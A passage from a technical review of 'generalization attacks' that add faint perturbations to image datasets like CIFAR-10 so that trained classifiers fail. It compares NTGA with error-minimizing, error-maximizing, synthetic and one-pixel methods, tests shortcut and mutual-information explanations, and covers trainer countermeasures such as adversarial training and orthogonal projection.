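Yu and colleagues looked for a property that different generalization attacks share. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. The table shows the training accuracy, in per cent, of this classifier and of a small network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons on CIFAR-10.

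| Input | Linear classifier | Small network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Untargeted adversarial examples | 91.5 | 99.9 |

NTGA's perturbations are therefore linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values for each class is enough to tell the classes apart. The evidence for this is training accuracy, but overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, since the same classifier reaches only 49.9% on clean images.

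Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere, such as grass in photographs of cows. A network can quickly reach a low training loss by using the perturbation to predict the class, after which training does little to teach it what the objects look like. The shortcut fails on ordinary images because they do not contain the perturbation.

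Separability shows that a shortcut is available, but not that networks use it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether they do in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. They trained ResNet-18 on NTGA data, then gave each training image a perturbation taken from another image chosen at random. The network predicted the perturbation's class 88.96% of the time, compared with about 10% expected if the perturbation had no effect. The figure was 88.49% when they added training perturbations to clean test images. On clean training images, the network's accuracy was only 31.33%.

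This is the best direct evidence for the shortcut explanation of NTGA. This evidence does not extend to every generalization attack, because the same test gave a match of only about 18% for robust error-minimising noise, which is designed to withstand adversarial training.

### How a faint pattern can outweigh the picture

A faint pattern can matter more to a network than the photograph because its small changes add up over thousands of pixel values. If all the images in a CIFAR-10 class share one pattern that uses the full perturbation limit, each image shifts by about 1.74 in the pattern's direction.

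A classifier has to distinguish this signal from the natural variation between photographs. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the images have about the same standard deviation along a typical random direction. The shift is therefore about seven times as large as the natural variation, so a classifier that uses the right direction can easily detect it.

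Photographs vary much more in smooth features, such as overall brightness, than in fine texture, so a smooth pattern stands out less than a fine one of the same magnitude. But networks tend to learn smooth patterns sooner, and smooth patterns survive the small shifts of random cropping.

### Separable noise without a surrogate

If separability does the damage, then any separable pattern should work. Yu and colleagues tested this with synthetic noise, which they made without using a network or looking at the images:

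1. Assign each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. Draw a random point near the class's corner for each image.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a patch of 8 × 8 identical pixels and join the patches into a picture.
4. Shrink the result until it is faint, and add it to the image.

The noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 13.54%. The same kind of noise reduced accuracy to 10.6% for DenseNet-121, 14.9% for ResNet-50 and 28.3% for VGG-11. Each perturbation had a length of at most 1.30, while NTGA allowed up to 1.74. However, the 1.30 limit applied to the perturbation as a whole, so individual pixels could change by more than 8/255.

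This noise transfers to all four networks even though it was made without a surrogate, so transfer does not in general depend on the averaging over surrogates or the smooth surrogate loss that Yuan and Wu use to explain it. A simpler account is that these networks all learn easy patterns first, so an attack that supplies an easy pattern does not have to match any particular architecture.

Yu and colleagues call linear separability sufficient for an attack to succeed, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they gave every pixel its own random value instead of using patches, the noise was still separable, yet ResNet-18 kept high test accuracy when trained with random crops and flips. Moving such noise by one pixel scrambles it, while a pattern of large patches mostly stays in place. A successful pattern must therefore remain easy to read after the usual data augmentation, which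 is a stronger requirement than separability.

### What is left for the kernel to explain

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective image changes, classifies NTGA as a method guided by training and puts deliberately constructed shortcuts in a separate category. This fits how owners make the perturbations, but at short training times the kernel calculation itself leads to a shortcut.

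In the earlier case of two equal classes and the simplest kernel, the similarity vote makes each perturbation follow the difference between the classes' average images. Let m be the average image of class +1 minus that of class −1. One full-size step from P = 0 gives training image j the perturbation

pⱼ = −ε yⱼ sign(m).

The two classes therefore get opposite patterns. A linear classifier with weights −sign(m) gives pⱼ a score of

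−sign(m) · pⱼ = εd yⱼ

which is +96 for one class and −96 for the other on CIFAR-10. The perturbations are perfectly separable, although the objective never mentions separability. The plots that Yu and colleagues made of NTGA's actual perturbations, which come from a more complicated kernel, fit this picture. Perturbations from the same class cluster together, and many of them overlap.

The calculation also predicts what the classifier does to a clean image. Measured from the midpoint between the two class averages, the average clean image of class +1 has a score of

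−½ Σᵢ |mᵢ|

which is negative. The classifier therefore tends to put clean images in the wrong class. In effect, it has learned the difference between the classes with the labels reversed.

The reversal holds in the altered training set only if the perturbation outweighs the natural difference between the classes. The average altered image of class +1 has a score of εd − ½ Σᵢ |mᵢ|, which is positive if the average size of the entries of m is below 2ε. On MNIST, 2ε is 0.6, and the average images of two digits differ by far less than that because most pixels are black in both. This probably helps explain why fully connected networks scored below chance on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 2ε is only 0.063, so a complete reversal requires a much smaller difference between the classes.

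Synthetic noise has no such relationship to the real classes. A network that relies on it should give more or less arbitrary answers on clean images, and an accuracy of 13.54% is close to guessing. The kernel therefore helps explain why NTGA can push a network's accuracy below chance and why the attack's effect depends on t. Using the kernel does not seem to add much damage on CIFAR-10, where synthetic noise leaves ResNet-18 with a much lower accuracy than Yuan and Wu's best attack did.

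### Perturbations from a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues replaced the surrogate with a simple linear classifier. Their method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), first trains this classifier on the clean images. It then searches for a pattern δ for each image such that the classifier predicts the image's class from δ alone, but assigns about equal probability to every class when δ is subtracted from the image. The data owner releases the image minus δ, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255.

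Subtracting δ removes the evidence a linear classifier would use to identify the class, and the absence of that evidence is itself a pattern. NTGA does much the same in the two-class example above when it moves an image away from its class average.

Liu and colleagues tested PIL on five convolutional networks. The table gives their test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | Clean training data | PIL training data |
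|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 92.11 | 12.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.54 | 20.32 |
| VGG-19 | 90.61 | 15.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.51 | 17.70 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 91.94 | 14.05 |

These results are strong evidence against the universality argument, because a linear classifier can represent very few functions and still makes an excellent surrogate. They fit the smoothness argument better, since a linear classifier's output has no curvature with respect to the image.

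They also complicate the early finding that attacks on convex models do not transfer to deep networks. Training PIL's surrogate is a convex problem, but PIL alters every image, which the early attacks did not. Transfer seems to depend more on how the data owner uses a linear surrogate than on the surrogate being linear.

Liu and colleagues propose that generalization attacks work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measure linearity with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel of a test image by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The method relies on the loss being locally close to linear, so a larger drop in accuracy should indicate a more linear network. When half of the training images carried NTGA perturbations, a step of 2/255 lowered accuracy by 21.1 points more than it did for a network trained only on clean images. All eight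 attacks they tested increased the drop.

This is weak evidence of linearity, because a network that relies on faint patterns will be sensitive to faint changes whether or not its response is linear. Measuring how the outputs change along straight lines between images would be a more direct test.

### Two opposite results for whole images

Yu and colleagues could isolate the perturbations because they had the original CIFAR-10 images to subtract. Someone training a model usually has only the altered images, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to whole images. It reached 99.79% training accuracy on NTGA data, compared with 48.04% on clean data.

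Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had already run the same kind of test on whole images in an appendix, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that earlier studies had tested only the perturbations. The two groups got opposite results for NTGA. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' linear classifier reached 31.48% on NTGA images and 53.94% on clean ones, so they called NTGA's images the least separable of all those they tested. The two groups broadly agree on most other attacks.

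The figure of 99.79% is much more plausible. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues themselves found NTGA's perturbations almost perfectly separable. They also developed a defence that fits a linear classifier to whole images and removes the patterns it finds. This defence works well against NTGA, which would be surprising if a linear classifier could not find the patterns.

The low figure may come from mismatched labels. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left NTGA out of their sample pictures because of the order of the images in the released data. If they paired those images with labels in a different order, the labels would have been effectively random. A linear classifier can still fit some random labels, because each of the 40,000 images has a small influence on the fit, about 3,072/40,000 or 8%. By a rough calculation, training accuracy would then be about 31%, almost exactly the reported figure.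 The mistake would have to be limited to this test, since a ResNet-18 trained on random labels could not have reached the 40.78% they report elsewhere. Rerunning the fit with the labels from the NTGA release would show whether the labels were mismatched.

### Shortcuts that a linear classifier cannot read

Separability is also not necessary for an attack to work. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give autoregressive perturbations as a counterexample. Each pixel value in these perturbations is a weighted combination of neighbouring values, using weights specific to each class. The starting values are random, so images in the same class share weights but need not share a fixed pattern.

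A linear classifier reached 39.58% accuracy on these perturbations, less than the 53.88% it reached on clean images. Yet ResNet-18 had only 13.77% test accuracy after training on images that carried them. A linear classifier needs a pattern that stays in the same place, but a simple two-layer convolutional network can separate these perturbations by applying a small filter everywhere to detect whether neighbouring pixels follow the rule.

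The counterexample rules out linear separability as a general explanation of generalization attacks, but it doesn't rule out a broader version of the shortcut account. In this version, an attack needs a pattern that is easy for the trainer's network to learn, and which patterns are easy depends on the network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable". The linear version still fits NTGA, because its perturbations are linearly separable and the networks rely on them.

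Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a fixed procedure generates the autoregressive perturbations, while most optimised attacks produce separable perturbations. They suggest that separable patterns are easy for an optimiser to find, but do not explain why. One reason, for NTGA at small t, is that the similarity vote pushes all the images in a class in nearly the same direction.

### Useful features behind the wrong answers

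The last-layer experiment described earlier shows that convolutional networks trained on NTGA data still learn some of the true features, so Yu and colleagues go too far in describing networks as relying on shortcuts and ignoring those features. The same holds for a vision transformer, whose features gave 60.53% accuracy with a new last layer, compared with 37.40% for random features.

The amount of useful learning varies between attacks. ResNet-18's features gave 57.12% accuracy after training on NTGA data, 43.31% after training on the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues, and 69.99% after training on the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the high figure to the presence, in adversarial examples, of features that networks use to classify images. A network trained on these examples learns those features but attaches the wrong labels, which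 a new last layer can correct.

NTGA falls between the two, which fits the two-class calculation. Unlike blocks of random colour, its perturbations contain traces of the real differences between classes, so a network may need to learn some features that also help with clean images in order to use them. Features learned from NTGA data kept improving until the end of training, while those learned from autoregressive data were best early on and then deteriorated, which is consistent with this explanation.

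For a trainer, though, retraining the last layer is a poor use of 5,000 clean images. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, and it reached 82.6% accuracy. Retraining the last layer is more useful for measuring what a network can learn from the altered images. An owner who wants to keep all information about the images out of a network cannot rely on low test accuracy to show that this has worked.

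### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues raise another objection to the linear explanation. Linear classifiers trained on altered CIFAR-10 images still have over 30% accuracy on clean test images, while deep networks fall to about 10% under the strongest attacks. If the shortcut is linear, it should easily mislead a linear classifier too.

The perturbations reduce a linear classifier's accuracy less than a deep network's, partly because a linear classifier does poorly on CIFAR-10 even when trained on clean data. Its score for an altered image is also the sum of the photograph's score and the perturbation's score. On a clean image the perturbation's score is absent, but anything the classifier has learned about photographs still contributes. In a deep network, the perturbation can override the photograph.

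The objection is more serious for the linearization hypothesis of Liu and colleagues. If a deep network had simply become linear, it should be roughly as accurate as a linear classifier, but many networks do considerably worse.

Zhu and colleagues propose explaining the damage through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compare the features a network computes for clean images with those it computes for the altered versions, and argue that if the attack works, the altered features should carry less information about the clean ones. Because mutual information is hard to estimate for features with many dimensions, they project the features onto single dimensions and estimate it from histograms.

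The estimated mutual information for ResNet-18 was 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 for random noise and 0.6126 for NTGA. Three other estimation methods gave different values but a similar trend. Across nine attacks and random noise, the drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in test accuracy, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

That correlation depends heavily on two of the ten cases. One is random noise, which does almost no harm, and the other is an attack that Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information. Without these two, the correlation in their published figures falls to 0.57, which could easily arise by chance with only eight attacks. Mutual information also predicts the size of the damage poorly. Autoregressive perturbations lower it more than the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues do, yet they do less damage, leaving ResNet-18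 with 17.41% accuracy compared with 11.21%.

The attack that Zhu and colleagues designed provides stronger evidence because it changes the supposed cause directly. They prove that, if the features of each class are close to a Gaussian distribution, an upper bound on the mutual information falls as the features within a class become less spread out. Their attack therefore makes the features of images in the same class more alike and those of different classes less alike. It leaves ResNet-18 with 9.95% accuracy, the lowest of the attacks they compared.

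But an easy shortcut would also produce tight, well-separated clusters of features, so this result supports both accounts. Telling them apart would require an attack that lowers mutual information without making the classes easier to separate.

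## Other ways to reach the same goal, and their costs

NTGA keeps the two-level optimization problem but replaces the trained network with a formula. Most competing methods solve an easier problem instead, and several of them run faster and lower the trained model's test accuracy more.

### Lowering or raising the training loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimizing noise, which makes the training images too easy. Its objective is

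min over θ and P of L( f(X + P; θ), Y )

so the weights and the perturbations both lower the same loss. A network learns from its errors. If the perturbation has already brought an image's loss close to zero, that image barely changes the weights. The owner trains a ResNet-18 surrogate for a few steps, adjusts P to lower the loss further, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors.

The owner can compute a separate perturbation for each image or one pattern for each class. Huang and colleagues found that ResNet-18 reached 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with class patterns and 19.93% with separate perturbations. But class patterns are riskier because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a trainer who gets a single original image can subtract it from the altered copy to find the pattern, then remove that pattern from the whole class.

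Error-maximizing noise, the method of Fowl and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. The owner trains a surrogate on clean images, fixes its weights θ̂, and then solves

max over P of L( f(X + P; θ̂), Y ).

The results are ordinary adversarial examples, which the owner releases with their correct labels. A network trained on them learns to associate real features with the wrong labels. Fowl and colleagues tested this by relabelling each image with the class the surrogate wrongly predicted. Networks trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as networks trained on clean ones.

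In a variant, the owner decides in advance which wrong class each class will imitate. This helps when there are many classes. On the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000, the variant cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the basic version cut it only to 36.63%.

A few months earlier, Huang and colleagues had found that error-maximizing perturbations made separately for each image did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 gradient steps per image, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and simulated data augmentation while crafting the perturbations. These differences may explain the conflicting results, although Fowl and colleagues also report that the attack works with a wide variety of settings.

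Both methods assume that the trainer's network will respond to the perturbations much as a ResNet-18 does. They make no other assumption about its architecture.

### Planning for adversarial training

Adversarial training largely undoes both kinds of noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, responded by adding the trainer's countermeasure to the objective:

min over θ and P, max over A, of L( f(X + P + A; θ), Y ).

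A stands for the changes that adversarial training would make to the released images. The owner looks for perturbations that keep the loss low even after the change that raises it most.

This robust error-minimizing noise assumes more about the trainer than the other methods do. Besides using a ResNet-18 surrogate, the owner has to guess the limit on A, called the adversarial radius. This radius must be smaller than the limit on P, because otherwise the inner maximisation can set A = −P, which restores the original image. Fu and colleagues also found that ordinary data augmentation easily defeated the noise, so they averaged the objective over random transformations of each image.

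### Methods without a network

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, change one pixel per image. Every image in a class gets the same colour at the same position. For each class, the program tries every position with eight extreme colours, which makes 8,192 combinations on CIFAR-10. It picks the one with the highest ratio of

average change / variance of the change

over the images in the class. The chosen pixel therefore differs strongly and consistently from the original.

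The search for the pixel uses no surrogate and assumes only that the trainer's network will rely on an easy cue if the data contains one. Accuracy fell to 15.56% for ResNet-18 and to about 18% for two compact vision transformers. But the change to the pixel can be far larger than 8/255, and the pixel is easy to find because its value is the same in every image of a class.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses no network but keeps a similarity function. It estimates each image's class from the labels of the other training images, giving more weight to similar images. The owner then alters the images to make these estimates as uncertain as possible. NTGA uses a similar weighted estimate at short training times, but it alters the training images to cause wrong predictions on clean validation images.

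With small enough steps, the method provably does not lower the estimated Bayes error. Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. This guarantee is of limited use to a data owner because it applies to the altered data, whereas the trainer will use the network on clean images, whose Bayes error stays the same.

### Why the rankings disagree

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) compared eight methods by training a pretrained ResNet50 on altered CIFAR-10 images. The table shows their results alongside ResNet-18 results from Yu and colleagues (2022) and from *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). All figures are test accuracy in per cent, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

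| Method | Pretrained ResNet50, 2026 | ResNet-18, 2022 | ResNet-18, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error-minimizing | 30.76 | 19.93 | 18.26 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 32.21 | – | 25.32 |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21 | 28.77 | – |
| Synthetic | 47.30 | 13.54 | 22.73 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 52.88 | – | 25.81 |
| NTGA | 55.32 | 33.29 | – |
| Autoregressive | 57.95 | – | 11.68 |
| Error-maximizing | 76.56 | 6.25 | 31.41 |

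Error-maximizing noise is the strongest method in the 2022 column and the weakest in both 2026 columns. NTGA's rank changes much less. Among the five methods that appear in both of the first two columns, NTGA is the weakest on ResNet-18 and the second weakest on ResNet50, where only error-maximizing noise is weaker.

The 2022 column mixes results from different laboratories. Its figures for NTGA, error-maximizing noise and error-minimizing noise (19.93%) match the original papers to two decimal places. Its ranking of error-minimizing noise, DeepConfuse and error-maximizing noise is probably still right, because Fowl and colleagues found the same order when they compared the three on one ResNet-18.

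Pretraining is the most obvious reason for the different results on ResNet50. A pretrained network already has features that separate many kinds of object, so it can fit the labels without relying on the perturbations. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also trained with a learning rate of 0.001 for 30 passes, whereas Wang and colleagues started at 0.1 and trained for 80. A lower learning rate and fewer passes keep the weights closer to their pretrained values and give an attack less time to take effect.

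Under these conditions, a perturbation may have to be very easy for a model to learn to do much harm. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's linear classifiers offer some support for this. They reached at least 98.99% training accuracy on images altered by error-minimizing noise, the one-pixel shortcut, DeepConfuse, synthetic noise or NTGA, and ResNet50's accuracy averaged 41% across those five methods. On the other three methods, the linear classifiers reached between 48.75% and 77.82%, and ResNet50 averaged 62%. But the pattern covers only eight methods, and NTGA fits it poorly, since its images are almost perfectly separable and ResNet50 still reached 55.32%.

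Pretraining cannot explain the last column, because those networks started from random weights. Wang and colleagues used the variant of error-maximizing noise that assigns a wrong class in advance. Their figure is 31.41%, whereas Fowl and colleagues had reported 7.25% with the same variant and architecture. The standard deviation of the new figure over three runs is 5.41 points, too small to account for the gap. Differences in how the noise was crafted or the networks were trained probably matter, as they may have in the earlier disagreement with Huang and colleagues.

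Yu and colleagues used random crops and flips, while Hapuarachchi and Xiong used no data augmentation. Leaving out augmentation favours methods whose patterns depend on an exact position, such as the one-pixel shortcut.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong conclude that NTGA outperforms autoregressive noise, but the gap is under three points, and they report one figure per method with no measure of variation between runs. The same caveat applies to NTGA's small deficit against robust error-minimizing noise. They also don't report ResNet50's accuracy with clean training data in this comparison, so it's unclear how much each attack lowered it. They caution that the results depend heavily on the dataset and architecture. Training a ResNet50 from random weights with the same recipe would show how much of the reversal comes from pretraining.

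### Hours, minutes and seconds

Crafting times for CIFAR-10 vary by a factor of more than 100,000:

| Method | Reported time |
|---|---:|
| DeepConfuse | 5–7 days |
| NTGA, ten rounds | about 5 hours |
| Error-maximizing | 30–68 minutes |
| Error-minimizing | 30–58 minutes |
| One-pixel shortcut | 30 seconds |
| Synthetic | under 3 seconds |

The figure for DeepConfuse comes from Fowl and colleagues, who give it for "simple datasets" in general. Yu and colleagues measured the upper figures for error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise on a V100, the same kind of graphics processor that Yuan and Wu used for NTGA. The lower figure for error-minimizing noise and the time for the one-pixel shortcut come from Wu and colleagues. The lower figure for error-maximizing noise comes from a test by Sadasivan and colleagues, cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong. NTGA took 5.2 hours under the same conditions.

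NTGA is slow even though it avoids training a network. Taking 250 gradient steps on every image requires roughly as much computation as 250 training passes through the dataset, a little more than the 200 passes Yuan and Wu used to train a single ResNet18. NTGA's kernel matrices require more computation than that. The one-round version of NTGA, which is often weaker, still takes about 35 minutes, similar to the noise methods.

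Robust error-minimizing noise takes longer to compute than ordinary error-minimizing noise. With J random transformations and K steps of simulated adversarial attack, each adjustment of P takes J(K + 1) gradient computations instead of one.

The difference in computing time grows with larger images. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yu and colleagues needed more than 7 hours to generate error-minimizing noise and more than 8 for error-maximizing noise, but synthetic noise still took under 3 seconds on a single processor core.

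How the data arrive can matter as much as the total time. Fowl and colleagues note that error-minimizing noise requires the whole training set at once, because the surrogate and the perturbations develop together. With error-maximizing noise, a social media company that receives images continuously can train one surrogate and then perturb each new image separately. NTGA falls between the two because it needs a block of a few thousand images to work well.

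### Is NTGA the only black-box method?

Hapuarachchi and Xiong call NTGA the only prevailing clean-label generalization attack that works in the black-box setting. They argue that the other methods rely on "pre-determined models", which may limit how well the perturbations transfer. But NTGA's surrogates are also predetermined, since each represents a single architecture.

The other methods also transfer well in practice. Fowl and colleagues call their test "completely black-box" because the owner knows nothing about the trainer's architecture, optimiser or starting weights. Error-maximizing noise made with ResNet-18 reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four other architectures to between 6.11% and 10.98%. Error-minimizing noise made with the same surrogate reduced accuracy to 20.25% for DenseNet-121, 18.89% for ResNet-50 and 29.00% for VGG-11. The lowest accuracy NTGA achieved for DenseNet-121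 was 37.79%.

A matching surrogate helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise generated with a ResNet-18 left another ResNet-18 with 19.58% accuracy and five other architectures with 24% to 28%. The one-pixel shortcut, which uses no surrogate, reduced accuracy further on all six.

In their survey of protective image changes, Zhang and colleagues call a method black-box if the owner uses only surrogate models and never the trainer's own. They therefore label NTGA, both noise methods, robust error-minimizing noise, the one-pixel shortcut, and synthetic and autoregressive noise as black-box. This definition is more useful because a data owner cares whether the perturbations work on an unknown network, not whether the method explicitly models uncertainty about that network.

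The dates also weaken the claim that NTGA was the first such attack. Hapuarachchi and Xiong date NTGA to 2018, but Yuan and Wu published it at a conference in July 2021. Huang and colleagues had released their transfer results in January of that year, and DeepConfuse was older still. NTGA was new in a narrower sense, because it used a kernel to predict the outcome of training.

### Differentiating through real training

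An owner with enough computing power can also tackle the two-level problem directly. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes the gradient that NTGA was designed to avoid computing. This metagradient measures how the result of a complete training run changes with its inputs, including the pixels of the training images.

Their algorithm works backwards through the training run, saving a few intermediate states and recomputing the others when needed, which greatly reduces memory use. They also adjust the training recipe so that its result varies smoothly with the data. Without this adjustment, even a correct gradient can poorly predict the effect of a larger change to the data.

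One application of the method is poisoning image classifiers, where it lowered accuracy about ten times as much as earlier attacks of the same kind. This attack alters only a small share of the training set, so the result is not directly comparable with NTGA's. The same gradient could be used in an attack that changes every image slightly.

Metagradients account for feature learning, which the fixed kernel leaves out. But each update requires at least one full training run, and the gradient is exact only for the network and training recipe used in that run.

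### Other uses of the kernel

The kernel formula also helps people who want to fool a trained network or to limit the effects of poisoning.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *The NTK Adversary*, use it to make adversarial examples without access to the target model. For a test image with label y = ±1, Hapuarachchi and Xiong give the perturbation as

p = −ε y sign( Aᵀ K_nn⁻¹ Y )

where A holds the slopes of the kernel values between the test image and each training image. This is the NTGA calculation for endless training with one simplification. Changing a test image leaves K_nn alone, so the owner of the formula inverts the matrix once and needs no further rounds.

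Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that these perturbations work almost as well as projected gradient descent, a standard strong attack, and transfer well between models. They suggest that the kernel may be responsible for the transfer. This is hard to reconcile with Loo and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that adversarial examples made with a network's starting kernel did not fool the network after full training.

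They also call this the only prevailing kernel-based attack besides NTGA, but that claim overlooks *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022). Hayase and Oh use the kernel to predict how a network will respond to a backdoor trigger after training, and optimise the poisoned images accordingly. In one test, their attack reached a 90% success rate with a tenth as many poisoned images as the baseline needed.

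Defenders can use the same prediction to compute certificates, which are guarantees that no poisoning within a stated limit can change a given output. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trained network with its kernel equivalent, a support vector machine. Because that model's training problem is convex, the paper can write the attacker's two-level problem as a single mixed-integer program and bound its worst outcome. Later work by the same group covers attacks that change the labels. The guarantees apply to sufficiently wide networks, so they depend on the same approximation as NTGA. They rely on it more heavily, because an attacker can test whether perturbations work on an ordinary network, but testing can't confirm a certificate.

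## How a trainer can undo the perturbations

A trainer who suspects that a dataset carries NTGA perturbations can still use it by training the network to ignore the faint patterns that reveal the class, or by weakening those patterns before training. Several methods bring ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 back above 80%.

### Why adversarial training works

In adversarial training, the trainer alters each image to raise the loss before using it. The problem is

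min over θ of the average of max over a of L( f(x̃ + a; θ), y )

where x̃ is a released image and y is its label. Every entry of a lies between −ρ and ρ, and the trainer chooses the limit ρ.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that this limits the harm from small perturbations. A released image is x̃ = x + p, where no entry of p exceeds ε. If ρ is at least ε, then a = −p is one of the allowed changes, and it restores the original image. The largest loss over all allowed changes cannot be smaller than the loss at that one change, so

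L( f(x; θ), y ) ≤ max over a of L( f(x + p + a; θ), y ).

Averaging over the images shows that the loss on the originals never exceeds the adversarial loss on the released data. The trainer never sees the originals, but can reduce an upper bound on the loss on them by reducing the adversarial loss. The inequality holds for any network and any way of choosing p, so it applies to NTGA, although Tao and colleagues tested six other attacks and not NTGA itself.

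The ceiling helps only if training can lower it substantially. The inequality can fail if ρ is smaller than ε, but a much larger ρ forces the network to ignore useful detail along with the perturbations. In practice, a ρ smaller than ε can still work. When Tao and colleagues limited the length of each perturbation to 0.5, a trainer's limit between about 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, depending on the attack.

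In the two-class calculation from earlier, a full-strength pattern on CIFAR-10 shifts a linear classifier's score by 96 towards the image's class. With ρ = 8/255, the adversarial change can shift the score by 96 in the other direction, so the classifier can no longer use the pattern to identify the class. The shape of an animal survives because it involves much larger pixel changes.

Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on DeepConfuse data and got 15.76% accuracy with ordinary training, 17.10% with random noise and 82.84% with adversarial training.

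Tao and colleagues also analysed an idealised dataset with one strong feature, centred at +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak features centred at ±0.01. An owner who can move each feature by 0.02 can reverse all the weak ones, much as NTGA tends to reverse class differences at short training times. The best ordinary classifier for the altered data relies on the reversed features and does badly on clean data. The best linear classifier under adversarial training uses only the strong feature, and they proved that it makes fewer errors on clean data than the ordinary classifier.

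### What adversarial training recovers, and what it costs

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used adversarial training with ρ = 8/255, the same as NTGA's limit. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on NTGA data from 40.78% to 84.85%. On clean data, adversarial training gave 87.16% and ordinary training gave 94.37%. Adversarial training itself therefore accounts for about 7.2 points of the remaining 9.5-point gap from ordinary training on clean data, and NTGA accounts for about 2.3. A vision transformer's accuracy rose from 32.67% to 71.95%, compared with 76.38% for adversarial training on clean data.

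The method is known to reduce clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues found that ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data fell from 94.62% to 85.18%. A variant with milder adversarial changes reached 87.43%, so a trainer can recover a little of the lost accuracy.

Yuan and Wu did not test adversarial training, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong did in 2026, using a VGG19 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The network reached 83.41% accuracy with NTGA data, close to the roughly 85% it typically reached with clean data. The inequality does not cover this case, because 4/255 is half of NTGA's limit. If every image in a class carried the same full-strength pattern, half of the pattern's effect on the score would remain. NTGA's actual perturbations vary within a class, which may be why the smaller limit is enough.

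Two other attacks held up much better in the same test, with accuracy at 51.09% on robust error-minimizing noise and 12.20% on the one-pixel shortcut. The first result depends heavily on the trainer's settings. With a limit of 8/255 and a different training recipe, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 87.07% accuracy from a ResNet-18 trained on data with that noise. The one-pixel shortcut still held ResNet-18 to 11.77%, because it changes its pixel by far more than the trainer's limit.

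In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (January 2023), Liu, Zhao and Larson reported that adversarial training raised accuracy on NTGA data from 42.46% to 70.05%, about 15 points below the figure from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The two groups' accuracies without any countermeasure are within two points of each other, so the gap probably comes from the adversarial training recipe and not from the NTGA data.

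Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took three gradient steps to find each adversarial change, so every weight update required about four gradient computations instead of one. A trainer has to repeat this extra computation for every network, while a method that cleans the images needs to run only once.

### Orthogonal projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed a much cheaper method that uses the linear separability of the perturbations against them. It has four steps:

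1. Fit a linear classifier to the released images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows, one for each pixel value, and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Factor W as QR, where the ten columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They span the same directions as the classifier's weights.
3. Replace each image x by x − QQᵀx, which removes the part of the image that lies in those directions.
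4. Train the network on the results as usual.

Suppose a two-pixel picture is (0.6, 0.2) and the owner adds (0.1, −0.1), giving (0.7, 0.1). If the linear classifier finds the direction (1, −1), subtracting the released picture's component along that direction leaves (0.4, 0.4). The original would also become (0.4, 0.4), so the subtraction removes the perturbation completely, along with the contrast between the two pixels. In a CIFAR-10 image, the method removes only ten of 3,072 directions.

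ResNet-18 reached 82.21% accuracy on projected NTGA images, slightly below the 84.85% it reached with adversarial training. Projection lowered its accuracy on clean data by 4.2 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 7.2. The linear classifier needs only 20 quick passes through the data, and training it longer often made the result worse, perhaps because it then overfits.

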